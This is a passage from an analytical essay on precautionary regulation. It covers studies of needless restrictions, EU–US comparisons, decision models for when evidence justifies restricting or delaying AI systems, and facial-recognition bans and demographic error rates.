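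The four needless restrictions were the US government's mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases resemble restrictions on a product. The swine flu precaution itself did harm. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome had affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

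Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless restriction is "misplaced" because only 4 of the 88 cases, less than 5%, were needless restrictions. That goes further than the evidence. The 88 cases are a collection of critics' complaints, so the count shows how many complaints passed a strict test, not how often precautionary measures turn out to be needless. It also treats every unsettled case as a failed complaint. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or needless restrictions, 4 were needless, or one in eight. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and half of those risks turned out not to exist, the share would rise to 20 of 64, almost a third.

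In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputes the verdicts in an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argues that Hansen and colleagues called some risks real without evidence that anyone had been harmed, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such criteria could make needless restrictions look rare even if they were common. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that the number of proven cases is small.

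The review refutes the claim that critics had documented many needless restrictions. The actual number is still unknown, partly because a restriction tends to stop people from collecting the evidence that would show it was needless. If a government bans a harmless additive in its first year, nobody will have eaten it long enough to prove it was safe.

### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

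Comparing governments might reveal the effects of precaution if some followed it as a general policy and others rejected it. People often describe Europe as cautious and the United States as willing to take risks. Earlier studies had mostly chosen prominent cases or a single industry, so Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this description on a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*.

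Researchers collected lists of risks from more than 200 sources, merged the duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Two researchers then independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. A risk on which Europe was stricter for 14 of the 35 years, and equal for the rest, would average 0.4.

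The average over all 100 risks was −0.02, or 0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to the judgements they were surer of. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, though the researchers had found no information about 12 of these. Europe was always stricter on 11 and the United States on nine. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14, and the other 12 followed more complicated patterns. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded from a smaller set of cases that the differences depend more on the risk than on the system of government.

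The political scientist David Vogel gives a different account, which the OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* summarises. He holds that American rules were stricter from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules then became stricter as Europe's public grew more worried and American politicians divided along party lines. Hammitt and colleagues found weak support for this. Europe did become relatively stricter after about 1990, but the change was no larger than if 3 to 6% of the risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Both accounts could be right if Vogel's pattern holds for the risks voters care about and voters never notice most of the others. The random sample gives every risk the same weight, so a major pollutant counts no more than a minor hazard.

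The scores also compare rules as written, so a law like Britain's asbestos regulations of 1931 would count as strict even if nobody enforced it. The researchers looked for the strictest large jurisdiction on each side, which could be a single European country or American state, so the results describe protection in those jurisdictions better than the average citizen's protection.

This makes the treaty commitment described earlier a poor guide to how strictly the EU will regulate any particular AI system. The comparison did not measure deaths, injuries or lost products, so it cannot show which side's choices were better.

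### Substitutes and delays

A restriction's effect on safety depends partly on what people use instead. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safer substitute for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974, when scientists argued that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

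Manufacturers replaced many ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but do trap heat. Over a century, the HFC adopted in car air conditioners and household refrigerators warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. It was still an improvement for both ozone and climate, because the CFC it replaced traps more than seven times as much heat. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too. Regulators would have been wrong to keep CFCs because the substitute was imperfect, or to stop monitoring the substitute once it was in use.

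Regulators can sometimes reduce one risk without creating another. In the 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat, because these preservatives can form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no other single preservative did everything they did. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of the department's monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no confirmable level of the cancer-causing substances. Bacon could stay on sale because scientists understood the reaction well enough to interrupt it.

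Nuclear power is a harder case. Operators connected 409 reactors to the grid in the 32 years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and 194 in the three decades after it. The OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the cautious choice, given what is now known about climate change. It is not clear that precaution caused the decline in new reactors. Hansen and Tickner point out that US utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, well before the Three Mile Island accident, largely for financial reasons.

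Slow approval can also cause deaths, as with the heart drug mentioned earlier. If that drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year and a regulator takes 18 months longer than it needs to, about 3,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify those patients, unlike the children whom thalidomide injured. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of preventive action are usually more tangible than those of failing to act. With medicines, the harm from delay is often less tangible than the harm from approving an unsafe drug, which gives officials a reason to delay too long.

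Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food, shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of such a delay. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and did not resume approvals until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at the usual doses. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, so a ten-year delay would cost up to $500 million.

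That is an upper limit, because many shoppers did not want irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illnesses. Hansen and Tickner think that alternatives such as better hygiene kept the harm to consumers small. By the same reasoning, delaying a medicine does the most harm to patients who have no other treatment. Hansen and Tickner also consider the 1968 withdrawal reasonable given the evidence at the time. The mistake was leaving the restriction in place after the evidence had changed.

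### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* (2023), Marietjie Botes argues that the precautionary principle is the most effective way to regulate research that combines AI with human genomics. Genetic data are hard to make anonymous and reveal information about relatives, and AI makes it easier to draw sensitive conclusions from them. Botes would count bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as irreversible damage, among the harms that justify precaution. She also criticises the EU's 2021 draft AI law for defining AI so broadly that it might cover a pocket calculator. Her argument is persuasive for genetic data because a person cannot change them after a leak. That reason is specific to genetic data, so her argument gives much less support to precaution about, say, a program that ranks job applicants.

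The legal scholars Vargas and De Gregorio argue in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* that European digital law has moved away from the precautionary principle. They say this is because scientists can test a food or a pollutant, while digital harms, including algorithmic bias, are diffuse, vary with context and are hard to measure.

This contrast is overstated for many scoring systems. Obermeyer and colleagues counted the untreated illnesses behind a biased health program, and Amsterdam counted needless flags. The harm from asbestos, meanwhile, was hard to measure at first, and Deane complained in 1898 that reliable death statistics for a single factory were practically unattainable. The contrast is much more accurate for misinformation or a loss of trust in public institutions, where even careful researchers may not know what to count.

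Software also changes, whereas a substance stays the same. An asbestos fibre from 1998 is as dangerous as one from 1898, so a century of studies could accumulate, but a study of a language model may describe a version that its developer has already replaced. Asbestos exposure did change as factories became cleaner, and for decades owners used this to dismiss the evidence of disease. An AI company can similarly dismiss an audit by saying that it tested an old version. Sometimes this will be true, as it was for the face-analysis programs that improved after Gender Shades. A regulator could ask the company to repeat the old test on the new version, which takes days or weeks. Finding out whether a cleaner factory was safe took 20 to 40 years.

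AI developers release products faster than chemical companies do, but some of the evidence also comes faster. Amsterdam's pilot produced a result in a few months, because investigators learn that a flag was wrong as soon as they find nothing. For harms that show up this quickly, a short trial can replace much of the guesswork that made precaution necessary with asbestos. Other effects, such as a decline in doctors' skills after they start relying on a diagnostic program, may take years to appear. By then the developers may have released a dozen more versions, so the case for acting on early signs is closer to the one for asbestos.

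Software is generally easier to recall than a physical product. Asbestos stayed in walls and pipes long after people knew the danger, and a London surgeon died at 47 from dust he had breathed as a student and trainee in the tunnels under his hospital. Nobody will know exactly how many women took thalidomide, because doctors handed out free samples. The provider of an online model can switch it off for everyone and may have records of who used it, which makes it safer to permit such a system while doubts remain. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall it this way, because other people keep their copies. Switching off a system also does not repay a family that lost benefits because of it. Remote updates carry a risk too, since a faulty one can reach every user on the same day.

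The last difference is between harm to health and harm to rights. Toxicologists can often estimate how illness rises with the dose of a chemical, but no experiment can determine how much discrimination is acceptable. Vargas and De Gregorio therefore see European digital law as based on constitutional values such as equality and democracy, with traces of precaution in the AI Act's bans. If a practice violates rights by its nature, a government can ban it without invoking precaution, because the harm is certain. Precaution is still relevant when the right is clear but the facts are uncertain, as when Amsterdam did not know whether its corrected model treated women and men equally.

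Vargas and De Gregorio also observe that these laws leave much of the risk assessment to the companies themselves. The history of asbestos shows how such self-assessment can miss harm. Three investigations within the Rochdale company found no lung cancer among its workers, but its doctor admitted to knowing nothing about statistics. Doll, an outsider, then found the tenfold risk. In the United States, a manufacturer refused the physician Irving Selikoff's request for its records, so he used a trade union's membership lists and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 long-serving insulation workers. People outside an AI company rarely have an equivalent of the union's lists, because the company usually holds the only complete record of what its system did and to whom.

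## Weighing mistaken restriction against missed harm

Even a regulator with a company's complete records would have to decide how much evidence of harm justifies a restriction. Requiring stronger evidence means restricting fewer harmless systems but permitting more harmful ones. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the best compromise. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s for problems such as telling a faint radar echo from noise, and the same mathematics applies to interpreting an audit.

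### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a regulator tests many scoring systems like the bank's and gives each a score, x, which tends to be higher for harmful systems. The scores of harmless systems average 0 and those of harmful ones average d, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so d measures how well the test separates the two groups. A harmful system picked at random will score higher than a random harmless one 76% of the time if d is 1, and 98% of the time if d is 3.

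The regulator restricts every system that scores above a threshold, x*. Expected costs are lowest when

x* = (1/d) × [ln(cost of needless restriction / cost of missed harm) + ln(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) + d²/2]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is negative for numbers below 1. Restricting a system that scores exactly x* has the same expected cost as permitting it. The threshold falls as missed harm becomes more costly and rises as harmful systems become rarer. If both errors cost the same and half of all systems are harmful, both logarithms are zero and the threshold is d/2, halfway between the two averages.

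Suppose 20% of systems are harmful and d is 1. If the two errors are equally bad, the terms in the brackets are 0, 1.39 and 0.5, so the threshold is 1.89. If missed harm is 20 times as bad as needless restriction, the first term becomes −3.00 and the threshold drops to −1.11. The table gives the results for 1,000 systems, 800 harmless and 200 harmful.

| Cost of missed harm, relative to needless restriction | d | Threshold | Harmless systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted |
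|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.89 | 24 (3%) | 38 (19%) |
| 20 times | 1 | −1.11 | 693 (87%) | 197 (98%) |
| 20 times | 3 | 0.96 | 134 (17%) | 196 (98%) |

With the weak test, the regulator can catch nearly all the harmful systems only by also restricting most of the harmless ones. The better test removes about four fifths of those needless restrictions and lets through hardly any more harm.

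The weak test is barely worth running when a missed harm is so much worse than a needless restriction. If a needless restriction counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed harm as 20, the regulator's errors total about 763 units with the weak test, compared with 800 if it banned all 1,000 systems without testing. With the better test, the errors total about 218.

Scientists conventionally accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist. A regulator that applied this standard to the weak test would restrict only 26% of the harmful systems. If each missed harm counts as a loss of 20 units, the regulator's errors would add up to a loss of about 3,000 units, four times the loss under the best threshold.

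A regulator can't judge whether the evidence is strong enough to restrict a system without specifying the restriction, because the losses in the formula depend on it. The loss from missed harm is the harm that the restriction would have prevented. In Amsterdam, this was the difference between Smart Check's errors and the caseworkers', not all of Smart Check's errors. A milder restriction also changes the threshold. Suppose that needlessly banning a lending system causes a loss of 1 unit and failing to ban a harmful one also causes a loss of 1. Confining the system to small loans might cause a loss of only 0.1 if it is harmless and prevent a loss of 0.5 if it is harmful. The ratio in the formula would then be 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the threshold would fall from 1.89 to 0.28. The regulator would confine 39% of the harmless systems and 77% of the harmful ones, with a total loss of about 155 units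 per 1,000 systems, compared with 186 for the ban.

All these figures depend on three assumptions: the regulator knows the share of harmful systems, the two average scores and the costs; the scores of harmful and harmless systems follow bell curves of equal width; and developers do not tune their systems to the test. If developers learn what raises a score, they may lower the scores of harmful systems without making the systems less harmful. The true value of d would then fall, and a regulator that kept the old threshold would miss more harm than it expected.

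### When the test is useless

If d is 0, harmful and harmless systems have the same range of scores and no threshold can separate them. The regulator has to treat them all alike, so it can only compare expected losses. Permitting a system has an expected loss of P(harmful) × loss from missed harm, and restricting it has an expected loss of P(harmless) × loss from needless restriction. With a 20% chance of harm and a loss of 1 from either error, these are 0.2 and 0.8, so the regulator should permit everything. If missed harm is 20 times as bad as needless restriction, they are 4 and 0.8, and it should restrict everything. The decision changes when missed harm is four times as bad.

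Both of these blanket decisions come from an ordinary comparison of costs, so even the weak precautionary and innovation principles allow them.

People who distrust a test are in the same position as if d were 0, even if the test is good. Suppose a welfare recipient thinks missed harm is ten times as bad as needless restriction, and a developer thinks the two are equally bad. Without a test they both trust, the recipient would restrict every system and the developer would permit every one. With a trusted test and d at 3, they would disagree only about systems scoring between 1.19 and 1.96, which is about one system in ten. A good test can therefore settle most of a dispute between people with different values, if both trust it.

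### Deploying now or waiting

The discussion so far has assumed a single decision, but a regulator can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a system yields a benefit of 1 per period if it is harmless and a net loss of 12 per period if it is harmful. There are two periods, and the chance that the system is harmful is 10%. Deployment for one period has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, so a regulator that considered only one period would refuse.

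Over two periods, the answer depends on whether anyone can withdraw the system and on how people learn whether it is harmful.

| Decision | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wait, while a test settles the matter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, when only use would settle it | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator permits the system now, it has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 12 in the first period, after which it can withdraw the system. The expected value is 1.8 − 1.2, or 0.6. Without withdrawal, the possible loss is 24 and the expected value is −0.6. If the regulator waits for a test, it gives up the first period's benefit but avoids all of the harm, so it has a 90% chance of gaining 1, for an expected value of 0.9. If it learns nothing by waiting, permitting the system in the second period would still lose on average, so it should refuse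 again, which is worth 0.

If a test will settle whether an AI system is harmful, the regulator should wait for the result. If only deployment will settle it, the regulator should refuse approval unless it can withdraw the system later.

These results assume that harm shows by the end of the first period. If it takes longer, as asbestos disease did, being able to withdraw the system does not help and deployment is again worth −0.6. The results also assume that the test is accurate. If it never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses harm, it must detect more than three quarters of harmful systems for waiting to be better than deploying a system that can be withdrawn.

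### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the gain from waiting for information option value or, more precisely, quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify some restriction of the activity that causes them. In the usual example, a government that keeps a forest can still clear it for farmland later if its plants turn out to have little value, but it cannot get the original forest back after clearing it. This reasoning compares only average outcomes, so it holds even if no one dislikes risk.

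OECD's *Quasi-option value* attributes option value to uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn, and defines it as the amount by which waiting beats the better of the choices available now. In the example with a test, if nobody can withdraw the system, the best immediate choice is to refuse it for good, which is worth 0, so waiting has an option value of 0.9. If withdrawal is possible, waiting for the test is only 0.3 better than deploying. Waiting has no option value if the regulator learns nothing from it. A regulator that postpones a decision without arranging any research therefore gives up the system's benefits and gets nothing in return.

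Estimates of how much option value matters in practice vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that giving up another year of learning about the benefits had a cost equal to more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvements. Option value was therefore a reason to delay the cleanup.

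Restrictions can also have irreversible effects, as when patients die waiting for a drug. Cass Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. When deciding about an AI system, it is useful to ask how likely withdrawal is to work and what damage would remain. If the system in the example had an even chance of being withdrawable, deploying it now would have an expected value of 0.

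The prospect of learning more about a harm can weaken the case for caution as well as strengthen it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, such as fuel that adds to a stock of pollution. If people expect science to reveal the size of the damage, they have a reason to consume less now, to keep their choices open, and a reason to consume more, because they can correct course once they know. In the model, the first reason is sure to outweigh the second only under certain conditions. One is that people's prudence, meaning how strongly an uncertain future makes them save, is at least twice their aversion to risk. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis once such other effects are taken into account.

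### Slow adoption of AI

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

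People in the model learn simply because time passes. The longer they go without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster and assume that if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. So the best policy is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

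In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, half of the sectors that adopt the new one cannot switch back, and the yearly damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because a faster-growing technology would also do more damage in a disaster. At the higher growth rate, the dangerous sectors should wait longer, but the safest should start after about 9 years instead of 18.

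The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate. The model reduces the value of future gains and losses by 4% a year, barely more than the growth rate of 3.8%, so future damage grows almost as fast as the model discounts it. A permanent loss then counts as much as 500 years of losses at today's level, compared with 71 years at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions, and also find that faster growth should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. The example is better evidence that the order of adoption matters than that AI should take until the 2060s or later to spread.

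Companies may have their own reasons to delay adopting AI. A business that installs today's model throughout its operations may find it expensive to replace when a better one arrives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that expecting faster progress can therefore lead a company to delay full adoption, even though faster progress makes AI more attractive in the long run. Because this delay is unrelated to harm to other people, companies' own caution is a poor substitute for regulation.

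### The reply that use teaches

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can recognise many misuses of AI before it is widely used. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm appears only if people use the technology. Regulators can learn a lot from lab tests of a drug or a building material, which behaves much the same way after approval, but less from tests of a system that changes how people behave. For example, a short test of a chatbot in schools might show that pupils put less effort into essays, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that develop over several years.

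The two-period example is a case of Gans's model. If use is the only way to learn whether the system is harmful, and the system can be withdrawn, deploying it now is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one in seven. Without any learning, the limit would be one in 13. Between those limits, a regulator should permit the system even though it expects a loss in the first period, because what it learns is worth that loss.

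The results are less simple when nobody can withdraw the system. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to the scale of use, so deploying to half of the possible users gives a 50% chance of revealing a harmful system. With the benefits and losses of the two-period example, the regulator should first deploy to about four fifths of users if the chance of harm is 5%, to about half if it is 8%, and to nobody if it is 10%. A regulator that could learn nothing would deploy to everyone at 5% and to nobody at 8%, so the possibility of learning makes an optimistic regulator slower and a mildly pessimistic one faster.

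The value of a small deployment depends largely on how quickly learning grows with the number of users. If the system can be withdrawn and deploying it to 5% of users would reliably reveal any harm, that deployment would be worth about 0.89, almost as much as a perfect lab test. Under Gans's assumption, it would reveal harm only 5% of the time, too rarely to change the decision. Real systems probably fall between these cases, depending on the harm. A few hundred loan applications may be enough to reveal a large gap in error rates, but Amsterdam's larger pilot left the bias in doubt. A trial with one bank cannot show what happens when every bank uses the same score.

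Gans's argument, like the case for permissionless innovation, works best for harms that appear quickly and can be undone. It also assumes that someone is looking for the harm and will act on it. A regulator that permits a system in order to learn from its deployment, but collects no data, accepts the risk without learning anything.

More recent models combine the two ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a developer that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time, but cannot scale it back down. The developer gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to scale up too fast. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the developer may go in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't have to know what the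 developer knows. If the developer stays below the cap, it probably has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Society would want the slower pace too, because it is less willing to take risks than the developer.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that regulators decide in two stages. The regulator first allows immediate release or requires an experiment, then uses the results to permit or withdraw the system. They find that taxing expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects.

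Waiting can also increase danger in ways that the two-period example leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress at the frontier of AI without competition. In this model, pausing the development of more capable systems gives safety research time to catch up, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Computing power also keeps growing during the pause, so developers have more of it for the next stages when they resume. Whether the pause reduces risk depends on whether the gains from safety research outweigh these dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so the value of an extra month is also uncertain.

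### Objections to the calculations

One objection is that regulators rarely know how likely a system is to be harmful, and the signal detection model's recommendations depend heavily on that probability. If d is 1 and a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the best policy restricts 87% of harmless systems when the chance of harm is 20%, but only 8% when it is 2%. Two competent experts could easily give estimates that far apart for a new system.

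The regulator can reply by calculating how likely harm must be to justify restriction. If there is no useful test and missed harm is 20 times as bad as mistaken restriction, restriction is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above one in 21, or about 5%. An expert who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should therefore both favor restriction. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of 5%, further research could change the decision and is more likely to be worth doing. This approach works less well when estimates range from one in ten to one in a million, or when nobody can list the possible harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit only partly avoids the difficulty. It protects against not knowing how developers learn, but the regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

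Some people also object that rights should not be traded for money, so nobody should weigh discrimination against a bank's savings. The formula needs only a ratio, not amounts of money. The ratio is the number of needless restrictions someone would accept to prevent one missed harm. Any regulator that permits some systems and restricts others acts as if it had chosen such a ratio. For example, with d at 1 and a 20% chance of harm, the 5% rule borrowed from science implies that missed harm is only about 1.3 times as bad as needless restriction. A regulator that would be embarrassed to state that ratio publicly should not use the rule.

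That reply does not show that every right should be open to trade-offs. A legislature can ban some practices completely, such as refusing loans because of ethnicity, and leave regulators to weigh the drawbacks of the remaining options. But when a violation is possible rather than certain, someone still has to decide how large a chance of it is acceptable. If a regulator treated missed harm as infinitely bad, its threshold for acting would be so low that it would restrict every system.

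The objection about who gains and who loses is harder to answer. A total of 0.6 may combine an expected gain of 1.8 for a bank's other customers with an expected loss of 1.2 for people in one district. By this calculation, deployment is an improvement, although the district never agreed to it. Regulators can calculate gains and losses separately for each group, give more weight to losses among poorer people, or require the people who gain to compensate the others. If the bank had to pay for all of the harm, the district would lose nothing on average and deployment would still be worth 0.6.

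Requiring the bank to pay compensation would also correct its incentives. Suppose it receives all of the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm, and so loses 3 rather than 12 in each bad period. If nobody can withdraw the system, deploying now is worth 1.2 to the bank and waiting for a test is worth 0.9, so it will deploy, even though society as a whole can expect to lose 0.6. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy, and add that the most harmful uses may come first, as when a social media platform profits from disinformation. Compensation would only partly solve the problem, because the bank may not know which of the people it refused deserve compensation.

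## Bans, moratoria and approval before use

Legislatures choose a legal instrument, usually without calculating how much evidence should justify a restriction. The instrument determines what triggers the restriction, who must prove what, and how the restriction ends.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who must prove what | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | A judgement that the use is unacceptable | Officials need only show that someone is using a system that way | Lawmakers repeal it |
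| Moratorium | Doubts about a use, or a lack of rules for it | Supporters of the use must persuade whoever can lift the moratorium | On a fixed date, or after a stated event such as a new law |
| Approval before marketing | A company's wish to sell a certain kind of product | The company must show that the product is safe and works well enough | The regulator approves the product, and can withdraw approval later |
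| Duties on high-risk systems | Use in a listed area, such as hiring | The company must test the system and document its safeguards | The duties last as long as the system is on sale or in use |
| Liability | Harm to somebody | The victim must usually prove harm, fault and cause | With a judgment or settlement in each case |

Suppose parliament banned automated loan refusals. A bank could not exempt its scoring system by showing that it made few errors, because the ban would cover every such system. If the law instead required approval, the bank would have to submit its error rates and wait for a decision before using the system. If the law imposed duties on high-risk systems, the bank would test the system, document the results and start using it, and a regulator might ask for the records later.

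The main difference between a ban and a moratorium is that a ban continues unless lawmakers repeal it, while a moratorium with an end date lapses unless they renew it. But some moratoria have no end date. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill under which federal agencies would need explicit authorisation from Congress for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. If Congress never gave it, the moratorium would amount to a ban.

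### Facial recognition bans and pauses

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance's main reasons were that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. Engineers might address the racial injustice by making the technology equally accurate for everyone, but greater accuracy would not reduce the threat of monitoring. The city accordingly did not specify any test result that would lift the ban.

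San Francisco's ban was at first so broad that it covered city-owned phones that unlock by recognising a face, and the city had to amend it later that year. It did not apply to shops or federal agencies, and it was easy to get around because the police could still ask others for help. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match.

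In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies restricted sales of facial recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition program for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it, and Congress has not passed such a law. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 with no end date. IBM's withdrawal allowed for exceptions, and in 2023 the company took on a UK Home Office contract that included face matching.

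Police continued to use facial recognition despite these pauses because other companies supplied it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that 10% of US police departments use the technology. One of their main suppliers is Clearview, which claims to have collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet. The report also describes how federal regulators barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after staff confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of incorrect matches.

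Britain expanded police use of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, and is now writing specific rules for it. The Home Office (2025) counted 962 arrests made with the technology by London's Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that it spread across police forces without any specific legislation. The legal scholar Asress Gikay favours regulating it over stopping it. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes an act of parliament with general rules and safeguards, and secondary rules that ministers can update more easily.

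In November 2026 the government announced a very similar law. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces will need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. They may use live cameras only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, but only in extreme cases. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law should also help the police adopt new surveillance technologies.

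The rule about wanted people may restrict very little, because it is nearly always reasonable to think that a wanted person could be in a busy town centre. The law's effect will depend largely on how strictly the watchdog interprets "proportionate", the other condition.

The government's evidence that the technology works comes partly from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, and the police reported 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the technology works, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

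In the United States, the sponsors of a New Jersey bill also want to understand how the police use facial recognition before they decide on limits, according to Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*. A moratorium would give them time to learn too, but the police would have to stop using the technology in the meantime.

### Error rates by group

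The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition programs that companies submit voluntarily. The best programs have become very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists describes a test on pairs of mugshots, with the threshold set so that a program wrongly matches two different people one time in a million. In March 2026, the best program missed a true match only about once in 500. The program that was best at searching mugshots missed about one in 30 matches when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs. Blurred images from security cameras are even harder to match.

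The gaps between groups remain large. In NIST's figures from March 2025, the top program wrongly matched two West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, and two Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. On average, the ten best programs made 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that such gaps appear even with excellent photographs. Each program applies one threshold to everyone but gives pairs of strangers from some groups higher similarity scores, which can happen when its training data contained too few faces from those groups. The test is also hard because the two people in each pair share the same sex, age group and region of birth.

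These ratios may overstate the gaps somewhat, because photographs from different countries can differ in lighting, cameras and label accuracy, and the narrowest groups are small. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But the company has an interest in reporting a low figure, and the police rarely have photographs as good as NIST's.

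The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that a large ratio between error rates can be a small absolute difference. It cites a program with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The argument is convincing for unlocking a phone, which compares one face with its owner's, but much less so for searching through many faces. If a program compares a Black woman separately with 1,000 others at that rate, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one false match, compared with about 10% for a white man. The police can reduce both figures by raising the threshold for a match.

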